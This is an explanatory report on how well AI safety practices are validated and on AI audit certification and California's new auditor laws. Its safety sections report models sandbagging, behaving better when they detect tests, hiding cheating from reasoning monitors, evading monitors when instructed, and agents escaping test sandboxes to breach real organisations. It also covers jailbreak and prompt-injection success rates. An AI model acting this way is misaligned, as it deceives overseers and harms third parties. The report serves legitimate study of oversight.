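It is even harder to find out how often capability tests miss an ability, and there is no good published estimate. Researchers have shown in experiments that models can deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging.

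### When a model recognises the test

Models can often detect when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that larger models are better at this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested Olmo, an open model, at successive stages of its training and found that it had the ability before any fine-tuning. Training on example answers strengthened the ability, and later stages left it about the same.

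Safety tests are less reliable if models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They taught two OpenAI models to reason from written rules against deception before acting. In tests that gave the models chances to break rules covertly, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

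But the training also made the models remark more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that these remarks made covert actions less likely. Part of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its situation is real.

However, according to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that what reasoning models said about being in a test had little effect on what they did. This and the earlier result could both be right, because Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. Heidari and colleagues add that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes, so counting its remarks about tests is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises them.

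One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it reliably behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

Forensic laboratories can test examiners without their knowledge by mixing test cases into their ordinary work. An AI developer can do something similar by replaying realistic tasks, but a model that looks for signs of a test may find some that the developer overlooked.

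### Red-teaming

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. They look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which redirect an AI agent through instructions hidden in outside material such as a web page.

A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, because other people can usually try it again. Bengio and colleagues cite a public initiative in which entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack leading models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 30.

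An assessor can learn much less from failed attacks. If red-teamers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds, the formula for examiners' errors would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.1%. That bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same population, and real attackers will look for something the red-teamers missed.

When OpenAI tested Astra, half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that it had not used to train Astra. It ran these tests without the additional protections it uses in production, so they measure the model alone. In tests of prompt injections hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

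The value of this improvement depends on how many times an attacker can try. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds if attempts are independent.

| Attempts | 96.23% of attacks fail | 99.79% of attacks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure, and repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing. But the table still shows why a developer can honestly report a success rate above 99% for a system that a patient attacker will probably get through. Gray Swan, a security company, also tested Astra, but in collaboration with OpenAI.

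### Filters against misuse

A filter is a separate program, often itself an AI model, that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues call filters a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, although filters use extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) provides some of the clearest numbers on how well a safety practice works. Researchers trained filters on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

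Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the filters and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions. Over about a week, 339 people took part. Four got answers to all eight, and at least one of them used a single method that worked on every question.

The filters made misuse much harder but did not prevent it. The evidence for this is good by the field's standards, because the first test had a proper comparison and many of the people in the second wanted the filters to fail. It resembles the evidence from a black-box study in forensic science.

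The filters covered only one class of dangerous information, though, and their error rate may not hold for fraud or cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful requests look much more alike. Users can also split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Filters offer little protection when a developer publishes the model itself, since anyone who runs a copy can leave them out.

### Monitoring written reasoning

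Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or rule-breaking.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating they tested, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When they also trained the model to satisfy the monitor that read its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it there.

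Developers can avoid this by not training against the monitor, which METR counted among OpenAI's good practices. But other changes to a model can also make its reasoning less informative. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this form of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

A year later, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Its score for controlling what it wrote in its reasoning also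 rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to Forkast.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade, so they show what the model can do, not what it normally does. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

Astra repeats some of its internal processing without writing anything down, and Forkast links the loss of legibility to this design. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other developers might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

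The decline also makes other evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaved in 2% of tasks and the monitor caught 90% of those cases, 1.8% of tasks would be flagged. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 45% of cases, 0.9% would be flagged. Both explanations probably contribute, and OpenAI's other tests do suggest that Astra respects restrictions better. Working out how much each contributes would require measuring how many cases the monitor misses.

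METR had anticipated this problem in June. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught this, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out.

The accuracy of a reasoning monitor can change with every new model, so a certificate for it would need a new study at each release. By contrast, once a laboratory has validated a blood alcohol test, it can use the test for years because blood doesn't change.

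### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations instead of its words. They use probes to look for patterns of internal activity that go with some property, such as the model treating its situation as a test. They also use steering, which means strengthening or weakening such a pattern while the model is running to see whether its behaviour changes.

Adjusting a model's internal activity could help when the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew in advance which behaviour the test would miss. When they adjusted its internal activity, the model behaved during a test as it did with real users.

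If steering also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted, it would solve much of the problem of models recognising tests, but there is little evidence so far that it would. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the effects of steering grew stronger with each stage of training, so a method tuned on one version of a model may behave differently on the next. Bengio and colleagues say that current interpretability tools rest on major simplifications and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. They also report that these tools are not yet common or known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

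Outsiders often repeat this research on open models, but they usually can't apply it to the leading commercial models because probing and steering require access to a model's internals.

### Containment of test environments

Developers test a model's dangerous skills inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it. Bengio and colleagues consider sandboxing an effective way to limit harm. In principle, it is also one of the easiest practices to check, because engineers can try to break out of the sandbox without knowing the model's goals.

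In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain agents during a test of their hacking skills, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In both cases, the test environment gave agents more access to the outside world than the developer had intended. An auditor could have looked for such faults by inspecting the network configuration, without settling any scientific question about AI.

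OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and with monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a workload. It also said it was using its models to attack the boundaries continuously in simulations, and that many workloads would stay paused until they met the new requirements. These measures are reasonable, and the simulated attacks should reveal some weaknesses. But in September OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past its network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot.

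In these incidents, two leading developers ran tests in environments that leaked, and they sometimes took days or months to find out. This does not show that containment cannot work.

### Failed claims and untested ones

Some claims about AI safety practices have failed good tests. Attackers have repeatedly shown that safety training alone does not stop misuse. Training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. A model can also score better on one benchmark without any reduction in the underlying fault. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge are often not robust.

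Other claims have never been adequately tested. Nobody knows whether interpretability tools can reliably find deception that arose by accident, how often capability tests miss a dangerous skill, or whether improvements from safety training last through months of real use. The Professional Standards Authority's rating for benefit would be red for both failed and untested claims. Developers should abandon practices that rest on the failed claims, but the untested claims need research.

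None of these practices yet has foundational validity in PCAST's sense for the models now in use. Filters probably come closest.

| Practice | Strongest kind of evidence | Independent replication | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Experiments with hidden benchmarks | Many developers see the general effect; nobody seems to have repeated the best study | Faults that nobody has thought to measure |
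| Dangerous-capability tests | Randomised trial of AI help for novices | None on the same scale | How often the tests miss an ability |
| Red-teaming | Successful attacks that others can try again | Common for known attacks | A failed search proves little |
| Filters against misuse | Attack tests with and without the filter, and a public challenge | Partial; outsiders have attacked one developer's filters | New attacks, and types of misuse not yet tested |
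| Monitoring of written reasoning | Comparison with monitors that see only actions | Limited for leading commercial models | Newer models may reveal less |
| Interpretability | Experiments on models with planted behaviour | Possible on open models | May not work on faults that arise by accident |
| Containment | Simulated attacks and real break-outs | Possible for outsiders with access to the test environment | Mistakes in how developers set it up |

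## What do today's AI certificates and assurance standards check?

Researchers do not yet know how well most AI safety practices work, but companies can already get certificates for how they manage AI. Most of the schemes available in October 2026 examine an organisation's routines or a tester's competence, and a few examine a product. The last column of the table shows how far each scheme requires evidence of effectiveness.

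| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Assessor | Yardstick | Evidence that a practice works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification firm | The standard, plus goals the organisation sets itself | The organisation must evaluate its own effectiveness, using measures it chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification firm | An accreditor | Rules on auditors' competence and procedures | None |
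| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | A firm that tests AI applications | AI Verify Foundation | Testing guidelines, finances and track record | Evidence that the firm can run the tests, with no required error rate |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished application | BSI | Measures such as correctness and toxicity | Test results for that application |
| BSI risk management assessment | Controls on one product's risks | BSI | Two general guides to AI risk | An assessor's judgement, with no required size of effect |

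### A certification audit

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in late 2023 and sets requirements for a company's AI management system. Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) divides these into seven clauses, including leadership, planning and support. The company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks from its systems and choose controls. It also chooses the scope, so it can seek certification for one group of products and leave out the rest of its work.

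According to UKAS, certification to ISO/IEC 42001 comes under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. That standard divides the first audit into two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready for the second. The auditor then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documented routines.

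Suppose a developer's policy says that a named manager must approve a model's biological weapons test results before each release. The auditor picks some recent releases and asks for the results and the manager's approval. If an approval is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity, and the company must correct any serious nonconformity before it can get the certificate. Someone at the certification firm who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant it. The firm returns at least once a year for a smaller check, and the company needs a full renewal after three years.

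An auditor who relies on samples can easily miss a lapse. If a developer skipped a required test for 2 of 40 releases and the auditor checks 5 at random, the chance of finding a skipped test is about 24%. Checking 20 would raise it to 76%. Checking all 40 would show only whether the developer complied with the testing requirement.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to evaluate how well its management system performs and to document how it tests its AI systems. But the company chooses the measures and the pass marks, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one's test catches nine in ten dangerous models and the other's catches only one in ten.

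ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that certify AI management systems. When it appeared in July 2025, BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms were selling AI assurance, and many of them also developed AI. The standard specifies what auditors must know, which should stop firms from sending someone who has never worked with AI, but it does not change what auditors look for.

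BSI also sells certification. In November 2025 BSI announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

### Which frontier developers hold the certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) to gain the certificate. Schellman issued it, and an American accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, had accredited Schellman. But ISO/IEC 42006 came out six months after the announcement, so Schellman could not have been required to meet it at the time.

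The announcement does not specify which of Anthropic's activities the certificate covers. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about commercial products, such as its API and Claude for Work, and deals with consumer products separately. Business customers can learn something from the certificate about how Anthropic manages the services they buy, but little about how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities or controls the models it uses internally, unless the scope also includes research.

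It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Neither OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, nor its *Trust Portal* lists one. But StackPosture, a website that tracks companies' credentials, marked the certificate as verified in June. The credentials OpenAI does list mostly concern security and privacy, so they help assess the risk that a customer's data will leak but not the risk that a model will deceive its user.

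Customers may not realise that a management certificate does not validate the AI tools themselves. In a survey of 8,911 working professionals that BSI published in 2025, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

### Singapore's accredited testers

Singapore has begun to assess the firms that test AI products. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the government's media and technology authority, planned to open its AI Tester Accreditation Programme by the third quarter of 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported the launch on 14 October, with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

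The published criteria for accrediting AI testers are both technical and commercial. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the programme launched, assessors compare a firm's testing services with guidelines such as an IMDA starter kit for applications built on language models. They also check the firm's track record, finances, capacity and ability to deliver what it advertises. Firms pay no fee, so the Foundation loses no income by rejecting a firm. Accreditation covers only specified kinds of testing and lapses after a year.

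The guidelines give assessors something more technical to check than a management standard does. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) explains that the starter kit covers five main risks, the tests to run for each and how to interpret the results. Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung told the newspaper that many testers just run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. He thought this was a useful start but not enough, because a proper test has to suit the application, its data and the tools connected to it.

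The Foundation's criteria require clear evidence for a firm's findings, which should discourage false alarms but does not show how many weaknesses the firm missed. The criteria do not mention testing firms on applications with planted weaknesses.

Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard should make results more reproducible and easier to compare. This would help testers check one another's work, which they can't do when they use different methods, although reproducible results can still be wrong.

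The Foundation warns that accreditation does not make a tested system safe, and that the assessment does not cover later changes to the system. The programme is aimed more at applications than at frontier models. It grew out of a project in which, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), testers examined 30 applications from 14 sectors. A firm that is good at finding leaks in a bank's chatbot may lack the knowledge of virology needed to test a frontier model for biological risks.

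### BSI's product assessments

BSI has announced three AI assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that one examines high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, under the procedure in the EU's AI law. This assessment is a pilot because BSI does not yet have the official status it needs to issue the legal certificate.

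The performance assessment tests a finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and filters. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts, and toxic. These measurements provide direct evidence of whether a product works, which a management audit does not. But a model could score well on all of them and still be able to help a hacker.

BSI had already awarded iVolution a performance mark in January. *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (BSI, 2026) says that independent testing showed the company's models and datasets were "performing as reported". On that wording, a model with 70% accuracy would qualify for the same mark as one with 99%, provided each matched its company's claim, so buyers need to see the accuracy figure as well as the mark.

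The risk management assessment is the most relevant of the three to frontier developers, because BSI will assess a single model and how effectively its maker controls the risks. BSI judges companies against NIST's voluntary AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk. Successful companies get a certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust. Both the framework and the guide largely let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The certificate's value will therefore depend on what evidence BSI's assessors accept, and the technical report should be much more informative than the mark.

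### Credentials for AI auditors

Individuals can also get certificates in AI governance and related subjects, but the UK government said in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of existing credentials was difficult to establish and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. It cited the AI governance certificate from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, as one that may cover some of the skills an auditor needs. The government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because practical courses are scarce and expensive.

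The government nevertheless preferred to start with a profession rather than certify auditors' methods. One reason was that firms often combine several methods differently for each client. A certificate for one method would cover only part of such a job, and it could discourage firms from changing the method as practice improved. The government also pointed to the Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification under that scheme takes six months to a year on average, and an AI developer may release several models in that time.

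It also cautioned that it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away. It suggested auditing as a possible first speciality because auditing is relatively mature.

The roadmap also includes £11 million for new ways of assessing highly capable systems. This money may improve audits more than the professional scheme does, since training and examining auditors can't make up for the lack of a good test.

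### Four levels of audit

None of these schemes gives outsiders the access they need to examine a frontier developer as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would provide it. Auditors would use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and would state how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

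| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the audit should catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, used from outside, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the system's internal workings, test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
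| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and authority to examine any process | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

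They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

The main reason to examine the whole company is that an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the developer. A company may have dozens of models in use or development, and the public one may behave best. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe on their own may be dangerous together. And a thief who copies the model from a poorly guarded server can run it without the safeguards the auditor approved.

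Much of this is not yet possible. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors worked out how to protect trade secrets and standardised their methods. They described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, and thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. Auditors would need reliable ways to account for a company's computing power, so that it couldn't train a model in secret, and hardware that can prove what has been running on it. Anyone who offers a "very high assurance" audit of an AI developer today is therefore probably overselling it.

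Brundage and colleagues define the levels by time, access, methods and independence, and set no maximum error rate for the tests. They want auditors to choose their own measures and, from AAL-2 upward, to look for sandbagging. But they acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques.

Whether better audits or better tests help more depends on how often developers hide bad results. As a rough example, suppose one in five new models has a dangerous ability, tests reveal it 70% of the time, harmless models always pass, and developers hide 10% of the bad results. About 8.5% of the models reported as safe will then be dangerous. An audit that ends all the hiding lowers this to 7.0%, while tests that catch 95% of dangerous models lower it to 3.5% even if the hiding continues. If developers hide half of the bad results, the share starts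 at 14.0%, and the audit lowers it to 7.0% while the better tests lower it only to 11.6%. Nobody knows how often AI developers hide bad results, so both improvements seem worth funding.

### What evaluators ask for

In late 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested and what they published. Some evaluators have since begun to organise, and Brundage and colleagues mention a new AI Evaluator Forum.

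Several of the proposal's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though they did not sign on their employers' behalf. Under the proposal, auditors would get generous access to the model, enough time and computing power, and test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. They would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. If a developer refused access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

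The proposal is weaker on payment. It allows developers to pay their own auditors below AAL-3, although it calls for urgent work on alternatives. Given the false reports in Gujarat, independent payment seems at least as important at these lower levels, where auditors rely most on what the company tells them.

### Paperwork and responsibility

A common objection to management certificates is that they reward paperwork. The PIP fraud and the South African hospital trial give it some support.

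Another weakness of ISO/IEC 42001 is that auditors partly judge a company against rules it wrote itself. A developer that promises to test every model weekly risks a bad finding whenever it misses a week. It would run much less risk by promising to test "where appropriate", even if it then did much less testing.

Defenders can reply that a management system makes responsibility traceable. If a company records who approved a release and on what evidence, an investigator can find out what went wrong, and managers have a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how clearly a company assigns responsibility. They argue that an auditor who knows who wrote a document and what incentives that person had can better judge how far to trust it.

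Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The company had gained its certificate about 15 months before the earliest breach, so certification did not prevent this kind of failure. But the certificate may not have covered test environments. If it had, good management could plausibly have helped, since a named engineer and a second person could have checked the network settings before each test. Record-keeping helps much less with a test for deception that nobody has validated, because the records would show only who relied on the test.

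Tracing responsibility also depends on who can see the records. The certification firm gives its audit report to the company, and the public normally sees only the certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators. Without such an arrangement, the company's own managers may be the only people who can trace who was responsible for a failure.

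## Who may audit AI developers under the new laws?

In most places, anyone can set up as an AI auditor. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that begin to change this. AB 1405 introduces a form of compulsory registration. It creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from doing certain kinds of audit. SB 813, which is close to accreditation, lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), recognising them as competent to assess AI risks.

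Neither law requires developers to undergo audits, although some news coverage suggested otherwise, including CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Summaries of SB 813 are especially unreliable because legislators rewrote the bill over the summer. For example, GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text below a summary that still describes a state commission the law does not create.

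### The register

AB 1405 covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the most relevant state law is SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework (a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models) and to follow it.

An auditor who checks whether OpenAI followed its framework would therefore probably have to register, but an evaluator who only measures how well a model can hack might not, because that test need not examine any control that state law requires. The ban might not cover much of the most useful safety testing unless the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, interprets the law broadly.

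Registration involves no examination or inspection. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor gives the agency its contact details, a list of any certificates it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. Rules of conduct then bar it from auditing its own work or a company in which it has a compromising interest. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the work under audit.

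The law's requirements for audit reports are fairly strong. The auditor must describe what it did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. If a developer refused to show the auditor its internal models, for example, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

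Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. But the law does not provide for random re-checks of auditors' work, so the agency will mostly depend on complaints.

California requires AI auditors to display their registration number in all advertisements for these audits. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the advertisements need not carry that warning, so customers could easily take the number for a seal of quality. US medical device makers, by contrast, may not present a registration number as a sign of approval.

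The register may also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which large accounting firms could afford much more easily than small research groups. The agency can charge less, but the state would then have to pay the rest from other sources.

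### Designation as an IVO

An auditor that wants to become an IVO must send the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. It can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

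An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses if the fee is at a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result.

Designation is voluntary, and auditors can work without it. A developer might pay for an audit partly because it risks being sued. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit could therefore help reduce a company's liability. This could create demand for good audits, but a company mainly worried about lawsuits may prefer the cheapest audit that qualifies.

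### The standard that legislators removed

SB 813 was a more ambitious bill in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member commission that would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would cover whether an AI system met state legal requirements. An "advanced safety standard" would cover whether the system went well beyond them and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, efficacy, reliability and security.

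IVOs were to specialise in the advanced standard. The commission would have considered whether an applicant could verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there, which is a demanding efficacy claim.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It pointed out that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists, often for years. Legislators eventually dropped the commission and both kinds of standard. The agency must instead identify existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

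| | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | A new seven-member commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Standards for AI systems | The commission writes a minimum and an advanced standard | The agency considers existing standards when it writes criteria for IVOs |
| What an IVO is expert in | Judging whether systems achieve demonstrable safety outcomes | Assessing risks and identifying the metrics and methods used |
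| Trials of the standards | The commission may run voluntary pilots | No provision |

The Chamber's criticism of the commission was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the pilots had to be dropped. A pilot could have shown whether auditors who used a proposed standard found more problems than auditors who didn't.

### Do auditors have to prove that their methods work?

Neither law requires this. Under AB 1405, an auditor must describe the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. Stating that it has used a method for three years would apparently be enough. An auditor that makes no such claims seems to have nothing to describe, so a careful firm that publishes its error rates could face more questions than a firm that has never measured them.

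The agency must publish the information that auditors submit, apart from trade secrets, so outside researchers could at least compare what different firms say about their methods. This may be useful if the firms don't redact too much.

SB 813 comes slightly closer, since the agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess risks. But the applicant only has to state its methods and provide the documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate, so an accurate application could still describe a method that doesn't work. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, says the law ensures that IVOs "use credible methodologies", which is stronger than anything in the final text.

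Even the June draft didn't require auditors to show their own error rates. It focused on outcomes in the AI system, and an auditor using a poor test can report a good outcome in good faith.

The agency could still ask for better evidence, because SB 813 sets only the minimum that the agency must consider. For instance, it could require applicants to report how often their tests missed faults planted in a model. How much designation means will therefore depend largely on criteria the agency has yet to publish.

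### Whether a register should come before standards

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complicated work. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and clear standards that courts and shareholders could rely on.

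Similar objections had already helped to defeat compulsory audits. SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement when they narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July 2026 the committee identified several other bills that had proposed compulsory AI audits, none of which had yet become law with the requirement intact.

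Unlike the business groups, the committee concluded from their letter that the state should first settle who could audit and under what rules, if uncertainty about this was the main obstacle. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, likewise argued that California needed a baseline for who could credibly evaluate AI systems.

Registration addresses the complaint about conduct better than the complaint about methods. Regulators can use a register to set duties for auditors and remove those who break them, without first solving a scientific problem. But AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many AI risks there are none, which registration won't change.

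But waiting for complete standards has risks too. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later policies need, and they want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI. A register could help with this if auditors reported their failures as well as their methods.

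Legislators also weakened some of the rules the business groups might have welcomed. An earlier version of AB 1405 restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information and barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no explicit confidentiality rule, and it bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

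### The faster timetable

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The table compares the dates in the laws with those in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes its criteria for IVOs | By 1 January 2028 | By 1 May 2027 |
| Register of auditors opens | By 1 January 2029 | By 1 December 2027 |
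| Ban on unregistered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

If the agency meets its new deadlines, auditors will be able to register 13 months before the law requires it. That should give the agency time to fix problems with the register before the requirement takes effect.

The order cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend stronger laws. Among other ideas, the agency had to consider whether large developers should host IVOs in their laboratories and whether an IVO should verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

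Under one version of this idea, verification would follow standards that an IVO itself considered adequate. The same kind of organisation would then both judge the standard and apply it, which makes it more important to know how the state picks IVOs.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits but specifies little about who is fit to do them, whereas California regulates auditors without requiring audits. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

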